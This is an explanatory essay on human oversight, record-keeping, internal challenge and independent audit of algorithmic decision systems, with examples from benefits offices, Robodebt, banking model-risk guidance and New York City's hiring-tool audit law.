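Case-level review checks one output, and system-level review looks for patterns across many. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division. Real-time overseers correct or stop single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about one patient. Systemic overseers study results over days or weeks and can have the model retrained or the work reorganised. Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. An overseer who finds a problem they cannot fix should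 be able to pass it to another layer of oversight.

An individual decision is easier to review when the software points to something specific that a person can check. A caseworker can do more with "the rent on the claim is higher than the rent on the tenancy agreement" than with "high risk". *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares two ways of helping staff check cases in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, before they authorise payment. One is a risk ranking, which puts the cases most likely to contain errors first but leaves the reviewer to search for a problem that may not exist. The other is an AI system that screens every case and flags a particular problem, such as a data-entry error. The comparison is a simulation that assumes reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they examine, so it cannot show how well they would do in practice.

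### How much can reviewers improve the flags?

Suppose the office's caseworkers clear 60% of the 800 mistaken flags and wrongly clear only 10% of the 200 correct ones.

| | Wrongful claims | Proper claims | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Cleared by caseworkers | 20 | 480 | 500 | |
| Still flagged | 180 | 320 | 500 | 36% |

The caseworkers have cleared 480 of the 800 mistaken flags and nearly doubled the precision. They have also cleared 20 correct flags, which lowers recall from 50% to 45%. But 64% of the remaining flags are wrong. If the office suspends payments on every claim that is still flagged, 320 people will lose money they are entitled to, and the office will be able to say that a person checked each case. For half of the remaining flags to be correct, the caseworkers would have had to clear 620 mistaken flags instead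 of 480, without clearing any more correct ones.

These caseworkers overruled the score half the time, as they would have if they had tossed a coin for each case. Coin tosses would clear about 400 mistaken flags and 100 correct ones, leaving precision at 20%. Reporting only how often staff overrule the score therefore shows that they can disagree with it, but not whether they do so in the right cases.

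### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A caseworker might ignore a suspicious claim because the score did not flag it, or suspend a proper claim because the score flagged it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the EU AI Act's explicit mention of automation bias.

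*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
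|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of these mammograms. The percentages may not apply in hospitals, because the AI product was simulated. A real one would presumably make fewer mistakes, though its users might then be less alert to them.

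*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38. Wrong advice therefore reversed a correct judgement in only 7% of the assessments, but more than half of the changes were for the worse. Time pressure did not make such errors more common, though it seemed to make them larger. The experts had already made their own estimates without the AI, which may have protected them. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

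In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. If a caseworker can confirm a flag with one click but must fill in a form to clear it, the office should expect caseworkers to clear too few flags.

Many experiments probably overstate how often professionals defer to a computer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did their usual kind of work. This is reassuring for a benefits office, unless it pays or promotes caseworkers by the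 number of files they close, since that also gives them a reason to hurry.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also err by overruling an algorithm when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. Simply urging caseworkers to be sceptical could therefore make their decisions worse.

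Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would resist advice they knew to be biased. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an arithmetic task or repaid more money. About a third worked alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

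The warning made no difference to how often people followed the advice. Participants who worked alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. An algorithm's bias can therefore affect people's decisions even when they mostly ignore its advice.

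In interviews afterwards, participants asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of what was fair. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the study that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and build a system that deals with human and AI biases together.

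### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of public algorithms. Some restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a person who approves everything. Others tell officials to use discretion, but Green finds that people are usually bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They are often based on the assumption that explanations help, although experiments have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

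Green argues that requiring human oversight that does not work is harmful because it makes a flawed system look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it cannot change a sentence, and that if it can, it still has the errors and biases that worried the court. Review at the invented office could give the same false assurance, since a minister could truthfully tell parliament that a caseworker reviews every flag even though 64% of the suspensions were mistaken.

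Green also thinks that these policies shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed sloppy detective work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. People can also blame the software. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

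Green does not want to remove people from these decisions. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that staff can oversee it. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green thinks officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they distrust it so much that they expect staff to overrule it constantly.

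Later research suggests Green was too pessimistic about what staff can do. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial (sample size 4,681) in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. They were free to ignore it, and they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

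Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. The teams' notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the score would have alone, but the trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone.

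The trial is strong evidence that a score can help professionals, even when it predicts foster care, an imperfect measure of harm. But the social workers discussed each case together, had information the model lacked and knew what the score was based on. A caseworker working alone through a long queue might have none of these advantages. The trial also provided the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, so it supports his proposal, though it weakens his general claim about human ability.

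Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied what happens when a score is partly arbitrary. A selective American university had two equally accurate models, which gave different scores to 73% of its 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data would also fit an effect of about 1 percentage point, which would be large because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The experiment can't show whether the officers used the score wisely or mostly ignored it. Ignoring it would have protected applicants from an arbitrary number, but the officers would also have lost any useful information it contained.

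Lee and colleagues also summarise field studies with opposite results. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County reduced the gap between the rates at which they selected Black and White children for investigation to 9%, when the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20%. In Kentucky, when judges departed from recommended bail conditions, they were harsher on Black defendants than on comparable White ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, mentions a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations.

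An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine concludes that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. According to the article, oversight can work, but people in the writers' own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they received an explanation of the algorithm. An office can therefore cite human review as a safeguard only if it has measured which errors its own reviewers catch.

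### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how people can notice a fault in many cases without getting anyone to change the method. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had reported. The scheme used no machine learning or fitted model.

Averaging annual income across fortnights gives the wrong figures for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. They would appear to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits, when they earned nothing in that period. The government then expected people to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were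 years old.

Before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging people's incomes did not appear to fit the legislation. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department about the scheme's errors. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals also began to rule that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings, although an appeal could have led to a public judgment on the whole method. It accepted the results for the individuals concerned and went on averaging other people's incomes. By the time it stopped, it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

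The tribunal could correct individual cases and Taylor could report the pattern, but neither could make the department stop. A fault in a fitted model would be even harder to challenge, because an official could not demonstrate it by checking one payslip by hand.

### Conditions for a real review

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For caseworkers in a benefits office, this means having the power to change the outcome, knowing enough to judge it, being able to concentrate and wanting to prevent harm.

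| What the caseworker needs | What the office can do |
|---|---|
| Time | Measure how long a proper check takes and set the caseload to match |
| Information about known faults | List the kinds of claim the score gets wrong, and state that only one flag in five is correct |
| Authority to overrule | Let the caseworker clear a flag and keep the payment going |
| No penalty for overruling | Make clearing a flag as easy as confirming it, and leave clearances out of performance targets |
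| A route for reporting patterns | Record the reason for each clearance, and name a manager who must investigate repeated ones |

The time allowed for each review is the simplest condition to check. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, 1,000 flags require 750 hours, or 20 weeks of one person's full-time work. An office that budgets ten minutes per flag has not allowed enough time for proper reviews, even if its policy requires them.

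Information about faults has to be specific, because the general warning in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment did not work. A caseworker can act on "The score is often too high for people who have just left hospital, so check the date of discharge", but not on "The score may be biased". Responsibilities should also be specific. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that it would be unclear which overseer was responsible for what. They also warn against productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

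The office can test its reviewers by slipping in 50 flagged claims that investigators have already found to be proper. If caseworkers clear 60% of mistaken flags, they should clear about 30 of these, though the number could easily range from 23 to 37 by chance. If they clear only ten, the office has a problem that more training may not solve, and it should not suspend payments based on their review.

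### Explaining the process to someone who objects

A claimant who contests a suspension also needs information. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes explaining the reasons for the choices made in building a system. An ordinary description of the data might be that the vendor used 20,000 past claims from two districts. A process-centric explanation would add why the vendor chose those claims, which people were left out and what harm that could do. These explanations are for affected people and their lawyers, whereas datasheets and similar documents are mainly for people who build or use models.

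Explanations of the choices developers made would be difficult to produce. Developers may not notice that they made a choice when they removed some unusual records, and different teams may have settled a question between them without writing down why. Somebody must also decide which choices a claimant may challenge and describe those choices in plain language. Yurrita and colleagues proposed such explanations but did not test them, so it remains unknown whether they would help people win justified appeals.

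Huang and Grote define contestability as having information that gives a person grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong. They suggest letting claimants ask the model several "what if" questions about their own case, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions would have to be limited, because the answers could reveal private data or let somebody copy the model.

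A northern claimant in the invented example would need both kinds of information. The claimant could ask what would happen if the same claim came from the south, and learn that the predicted risk would fall by four fifths. The office might reply that northern claims really are riskier, and its records would seem to prove it. To answer that, the claimant would have to know that the northern branch had investigated five times as many claims.

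## Records, internal challenge and independent audit

The northern claimant can learn that one branch investigated five times as many claims only if somebody recorded how many claims each branch investigated. Most other questions about the score also depend on records. If nobody recorded how many models the vendor tried, or what a caseworker saw before suspending a payment, nobody can reliably find out a year later.

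### What to record at each stage

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable if the organisation keeps suitable records at every stage, so that others can later examine the whole process or a single decision. They took the approach from English administrative law, where courts mostly review how an official reached a decision, for instance whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rather than its merits. A reviewer can examine the use of a model in the same way, without following its calculations, by checking which features the developers chose, which data they used and what the caseworker saw.

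| Stage | Records to keep | A question they would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Aims of the system, impact assessments, tender documents, contracts | Did anyone consider another target before the office bought the score? |
| Model building | Origin of the data, treatment of missing values, choice of proxies, models tried and discarded, test results | How many claims did each branch investigate? |
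| Decision-making | Model version, inputs, outputs, what staff saw and did, what happened next | Which version flagged this claim, and who stopped the payment? |
| Investigation | Audits, findings, repairs, disclosures to outsiders | Has anyone reported this fault before? |

The decision-making stage needs records of what staff do as well as a procedures manual, because staff often work differently from the manual. Under the manual, caseworkers may be required to phone every claimant before suspending a payment, but the office needs a call log to know whether they do.

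People also leave information out of records because it never occurs to them that anyone will need it, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". The computer system in the two invented districts had no entry for "never investigated", perhaps because nobody expected a reviewer to ask. The vendor does most of the model building, so the office has to secure access to the records of that work in the contract, before it pays.

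Recording everything would not solve the problem. A tribunal that receives thousands of pages of logs may never find the page that matters, whether the office buried it deliberately or didn't think about what the tribunal needed. A complete log would also contain a lot about claimants' health, income and families. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be relevant to the people likely to ask for them, accurate, proportionate and understandable. Gaps in the records can also mislead. If the office logs only what caseworkers do, a fault in the training data will look like a series of caseworkers' mistakes.

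### Datasheets and model cards

Developers have standard forms for some of these records. A datasheet, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, records why a dataset was created, what it contains, how the data were collected, cleaned and labelled, what the dataset is suitable for and who maintains it. A model card, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, describes a finished model's intended use, its performance, how that performance varies between groups, the data behind the model and its known limits.

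Often no single person can complete a datasheet. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the people who collect data may work for a different organisation from those who clean it. In the invented case, the branches know how they chose claims to investigate, and the vendor knows which records it dropped.

Many developers leave model cards incomplete. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) describes a study by Liang and colleagues of models whose developers were encouraged to write model cards. Fewer than half of the models had one. Developers filled in the training and citation sections most often, but completed the sections on risks, limitations and biases in fewer than 20% of cards.

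Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, checked ten model cards against 43 requirements drawn from ethical guidelines and documentation standards. All ten cards had information about the quality of the training or evaluation. None explained where, how and when the developers had obtained and processed the training data, or how someone could contest a harmful output, and only one reported an audit. Earlier studies had singled out five of the ten as good examples, so the average card is probably worse. But these cards describe general-purpose models that anyone can download, such as speech recognisers and text generators, and a vendor with a single demanding customer might provide better documentation.

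Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat model cards as marketing. Appel puts more weight on the effort of writing them, which is greatest for people who are not machine-learning experts. Either way, a benefits office that only asks for "a model card" will probably receive the performance figures it already has. It would do better to list its questions in the contract, starting with how investigators chose the past claims.

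### What the record of one decision should contain

Organisations tend to keep the evidence for a decision and its outcome, but less often record how they got from one to the other. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a standard for recording that step. The record must be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, retrace it and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. For an invented suspension, the answers might look like this.

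| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | A caseworker proposed suspending housing payments after the score flagged the claim |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Only one flag in five is correct, and the claimant disputes the rent figure |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The claim form, the tenancy agreement, the score and notes of a phone call |
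| Who decided? | A named senior caseworker |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Payments may not exceed the rent due, and the rent claimed is higher than the rent in the agreement |
| What resulted, and for how long? | Housing payments suspended for 28 days |
| What does the decision not establish? | That the claimant was dishonest |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The agreement on file is the current one |
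| Can someone repeat the decision? | The rent comparison, yes; the caseworker's impression of the phone call, no |
| Where and on what grounds can the claimant challenge it? | By sending a newer agreement to the review team, or by appealing to the tribunal |

An office that suspended the payment because of the score alone would struggle to fill in the row about the rule, since no benefits rule forbids having a high score. Whoever decides should also write the record when making the decision, because a reader cannot tell whether a reason written months later is the real one or an excuse.

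Software can check only part of a decision record. Brandes tested a record format on invented cases and found that its built-in check accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the route of challenge were all blank. Stricter checks caught the blanks, but no general check can tell whether an answer is specific or a stock phrase, or whether it is true. Brandes changed one record to show a split vote as unanimous, and it passed every check. Only a log that the decision-maker had not written could have exposed the change.

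A truthful record of a bad decision is much more useful. In another of Brandes's cases, a computer system wrongly applied a rule to a change in a clinical trial. The rule covered only changes made after patients had begun to enrol, and this change was made earlier. The record gave the dates of the change and the start of enrolment, so a reader could find the error by applying the rule again.

Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, as EU law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform entered "VIDE", the French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its work, so another reader might count somewhat differently. Nobody has yet tested whether people who receive fuller records are better at finding mistakes.

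False records are a practical concern. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisations automatically recorded information about these systems. Half of all respondents thought record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better. But 23 had seen employees resist or evade record-keeping, and one described people altering records in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing them back after the audit.

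In optional comments about what their organisations had recorded while building a system, 13 people mentioned how it operated or how people used it, and only one mentioned the sources of the data. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had five years' experience or less, so these figures may not apply to public offices. Still, an office would be wise to store copies of its logs where the staff whose actions they record cannot edit them.

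### Effective challenge

Someone has to read the records and be able to act on them. American banking regulators call this "effective challenge" in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which three regulators issued jointly in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The term means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed at any point from development to daily use.

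A reviewer can easily meet one or two of these conditions and miss the third. The vendor's data scientists have the expertise, but their employer sells the score. A caseworker has no stake in the sale but probably cannot judge how the vendor fitted the model. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who reported Robodebt's errors, had the knowledge but lacked the standing. A data scientist on the office's own staff could meet all three if they did not report to the manager who bought the score.

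The guidance divides model validation into three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, challengers examine the design, including the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the tests that developers ran during development. In the benefits office, they should ask at this stage whether "overpayment recorded" means fraud. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, clients or conditions change.

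The invented districts show why outcomes analysis alone is not enough. The model's predictions matched the recorded outcomes almost perfectly because the same uneven investigations had produced both the training and test records. Someone assessing conceptual soundness would have asked how the branches chose which claims to investigate.

Banks buy many of their models, and the guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. It still calls for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results. It does not cover what a bank should do if the vendor refuses to explain the model. Before the purchase, the bank can still decline to buy the model, which is a good reason to involve the challenger at that stage. The guidance also generally calls for validation before first use, but it allows urgent exceptions, during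 which the bank might limit its use of the model or monitor it more closely.

SR 26-2, which is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, is not binding. It states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators justify this flexibility by noting that practices that suit one bank may not suit another. That is reasonable for the details, but it lets managers decide how much standing to give a challenger who may need to overrule them.

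The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It would therefore not cover the AI agent that produced the £14 estimate, although a bank is still supposed to decide on suitable controls for such tools. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, so it would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

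This guidance defines model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences, such as losses and mistaken business decisions. Under that definition, a creditworthy applicant whom a bank turns away might count only as lost profit. A benefits office that borrows from the guidance therefore needs a challenger whose duties explicitly include checking for harm to claimants.

### What auditors can find with different kinds of access

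An internal challenger is still an employee, so outsiders may want an independent audit. What an auditor can find depends heavily on what they can access. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a system and reading its answers. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the three levels of access they distinguished: "black-box" access to outputs, "white-box" access to the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to information about its development and deployment.

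| What the auditor can examine | Faults this can reveal | Faults it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Unequal error rates, if the auditor knows the true outcomes; scores that change with the address | Why the address matters; leakage |
| The model as well | Reliance on a field that should not count | Wrong labels; luck in choosing the best of many models |
| Development data, code, documents and staff | Leakage, uneven investigations, poorly chosen targets, discarded alternatives | Anything that nobody recorded or remembers |

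Suppose an auditor suspects that the score treats northern claimants unfairly. An auditor who has access only to outputs can submit the same claim twice, changing only the district, and see whether the score changes. An auditor who has the model can also see how it uses the district. Either auditor would still need the branches' investigation records to find out whether northern claims really are riskier.

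An auditor with good information about outcomes can sometimes expose a weak model from its outputs alone. The researchers who tested Epic's first sepsis model had that information in their own hospital's records.

A public office that buys a model usually has an intermediate level of access to it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term "grey-box" for an organisation that has the logs and settings of a vendor's system but not the model's weights or training data. The office's own auditors would have this access, while a regulator investigating after something had gone wrong might have only the outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that developers' internal teams have the deepest technical access, but that outsiders often see behaviour that controlled tests do not produce. Each group is therefore likely to miss some faults that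 the other could find.

Documents and code do not contain everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the largest AI companies, lists reports of earlier reviews and interviews with staff, executives and board members among its types of access. An auditor of the benefits score would want to interview the clerks who enter the data, because they would know when staff fill in each field, such as the suspension date, and the code may not show this.

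Technical evidence can also look stronger than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared ways of presenting evidence in 60 audit cases. One condition paired each case with internal model evidence from a different case, to test whether the evidence's content mattered or only its format. The paper does not conclude that access to a model's internals generally improves audits. An office should ask both how much access an auditor had and what the auditor did with it.

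### A trial of third-party assurance

In accounting, an audit checks a company's statements against its records, whereas assurance also examines the processes that produced them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their assessors come from outside the team that builds and runs the system, ideally visit several times during its development, and recommend improvements as well as find faults.

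The assessors first identify who leads, designs, develops, deploys and uses the system, and whom it affects. They interview these people about each stage of the work and collect data, code and documents. They then grade every part of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the team's process and once for the result. For example, a team that never considered how staff currently do the task gets the lowest process grade for that part. The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which means the assessors had too little access to judge it.

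Kim and colleagues tried this on two systems. One labelled business documents for a large company, which had already abandoned it. Interviews with four employees revealed that the company had gone ahead with little evidence that the project was feasible, partly to show that it was doing something with AI. One interviewee described "building something that no one was asking for". The other system, which a public agency was still testing, was meant to help allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed about it was a user who wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and some of their knowledge was lost when they left.

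These findings are useful, and a test of the model's accuracy would probably have missed all of them. But the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested only the interview half of their method. They also did not compare it with an ordinary internal review. They asked six experts about the method. Most thought it sound and usable, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, and the American standards agency NIST helped to fund the research.

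### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits of certain automated tools used in hiring and promotion. An employer using such a tool must have had it audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

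The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how often it scores them above the median. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. The required figures don't measure whether the tool picks good employees.

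Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for the published results and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, by an industry estimate. Just over half of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

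Missing information makes many of the better ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the example above had another 20 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 are women and none goes forward, women's selection rate falls to 40 out of 120, and the ratio to 0.67. If they all go forward, the ratio rises to 1. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when the researchers instead assumed that they resembled the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

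An employer may also publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. Suppose one company considers 900 men and 900 women and selects half of each. Another uses the same tool with a different threshold and selects 50 of 100 men but 20 of 100 women. The second company's ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.4. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women are selected, so the ratio is 0.94, and both companies may publish that figure.

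Some audits barely tested the tool. The law allows "test data" when there are too few real applications, and about one report in six relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group, so such an audit will tend to find roughly equal rates for all groups however the real tool behaves. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

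That does not prove that the auditor never fails anyone, because employers can withhold bad results. *Null Compliance* looked for postings by 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The paper suggests that lawyers may advise a company to break the city's law instead of publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in court. Other employers may have posted nothing because they decided that the law did not cover their tools, and outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.

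DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

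The city has a similar weakness in its own offices, because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), which covers a later state audit. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual inventory listed a record number of tools. That may reflect better reporting, but it does not show how many tools the agencies left out.

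Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit every audit to a central public register, keep old versions available and state which version of the tool the auditor examined. A register would make missing audits easier to notice, but only for employers known to use a tool. The law would also need to set standards for test data to stop auditors from using random scores.

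### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor who depends on a vendor for future work has a reason not to upset it. The office could reduce this pressure by having a public audit body choose the auditor and fix the fee in advance. It should also promise, before anyone knows the result, to publish the report. Independence doesn't make up for a narrow assignment, though. Deloitte's approval of Amsterdam's Smart Check could not show how the model would behave in live use.

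Time and money limit how thorough an audit can be. Kim and colleagues' interviews lasted one to two hours each, so the seven at the housing agency took 7 to 14 hours, not counting analysis. A proper examination of the data and code would add far more. The researchers suggest that organisations with little money get outside scrutiny while they are still deciding whether to build a system, because mistakes are cheaper to fix then and the people who made the choices are still there. That would have suited the document-labelling project. An office buying a finished score would probably get more from an auditor who examined the training labels and ran one test on new claims.

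Vendors may object that an audit would expose their methods, and claimants' files also need protection. An auditor can examine the methods and the files on the vendor's or the office's computers, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish the findings without the code or the personal records. The report should list any data, documents and staff the auditor could not access. If the vendor withheld the investigation records, for example, the report should state that the auditor could not check whether northern claims are really riskier.

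## Legal rights to obtain answers

If a vendor turns an auditor away, the auditor can only report the refusal. Claimants, regulators and courts can sometimes force the vendor or the office to answer. The law they use determines who can force an answer and about which stage of the work.

| Law | Who may ask | What the answer covers | What they can do about a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The affected person | How the model used that person's data, and the output | Complain to the data protection authority or sue |
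| EU AI Act, right to an explanation | The affected person | The part the output played in the decision | Complain to a national regulator |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Regulators | Data, fitting process and model | Fine the company or restrict the product |
| American credit law | A rejected applicant | The main reasons for the rejection | Sue for damages |
| American constitutional law | Someone whom a public body deprives of liberty, a job or a benefit | Whatever a fair challenge requires, which can include any stage | Ask a court to stop the body using the score |
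| UK data protection law | The affected person | How the model used that person's data, and the output | Complain to the regulator or sue |
| UK freedom of information law | Anyone | Records that a public body holds about any stage | Complain to the regulator, then appeal to a tribunal |

### When does a score count as a decision?

Articles 15 and 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.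 Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

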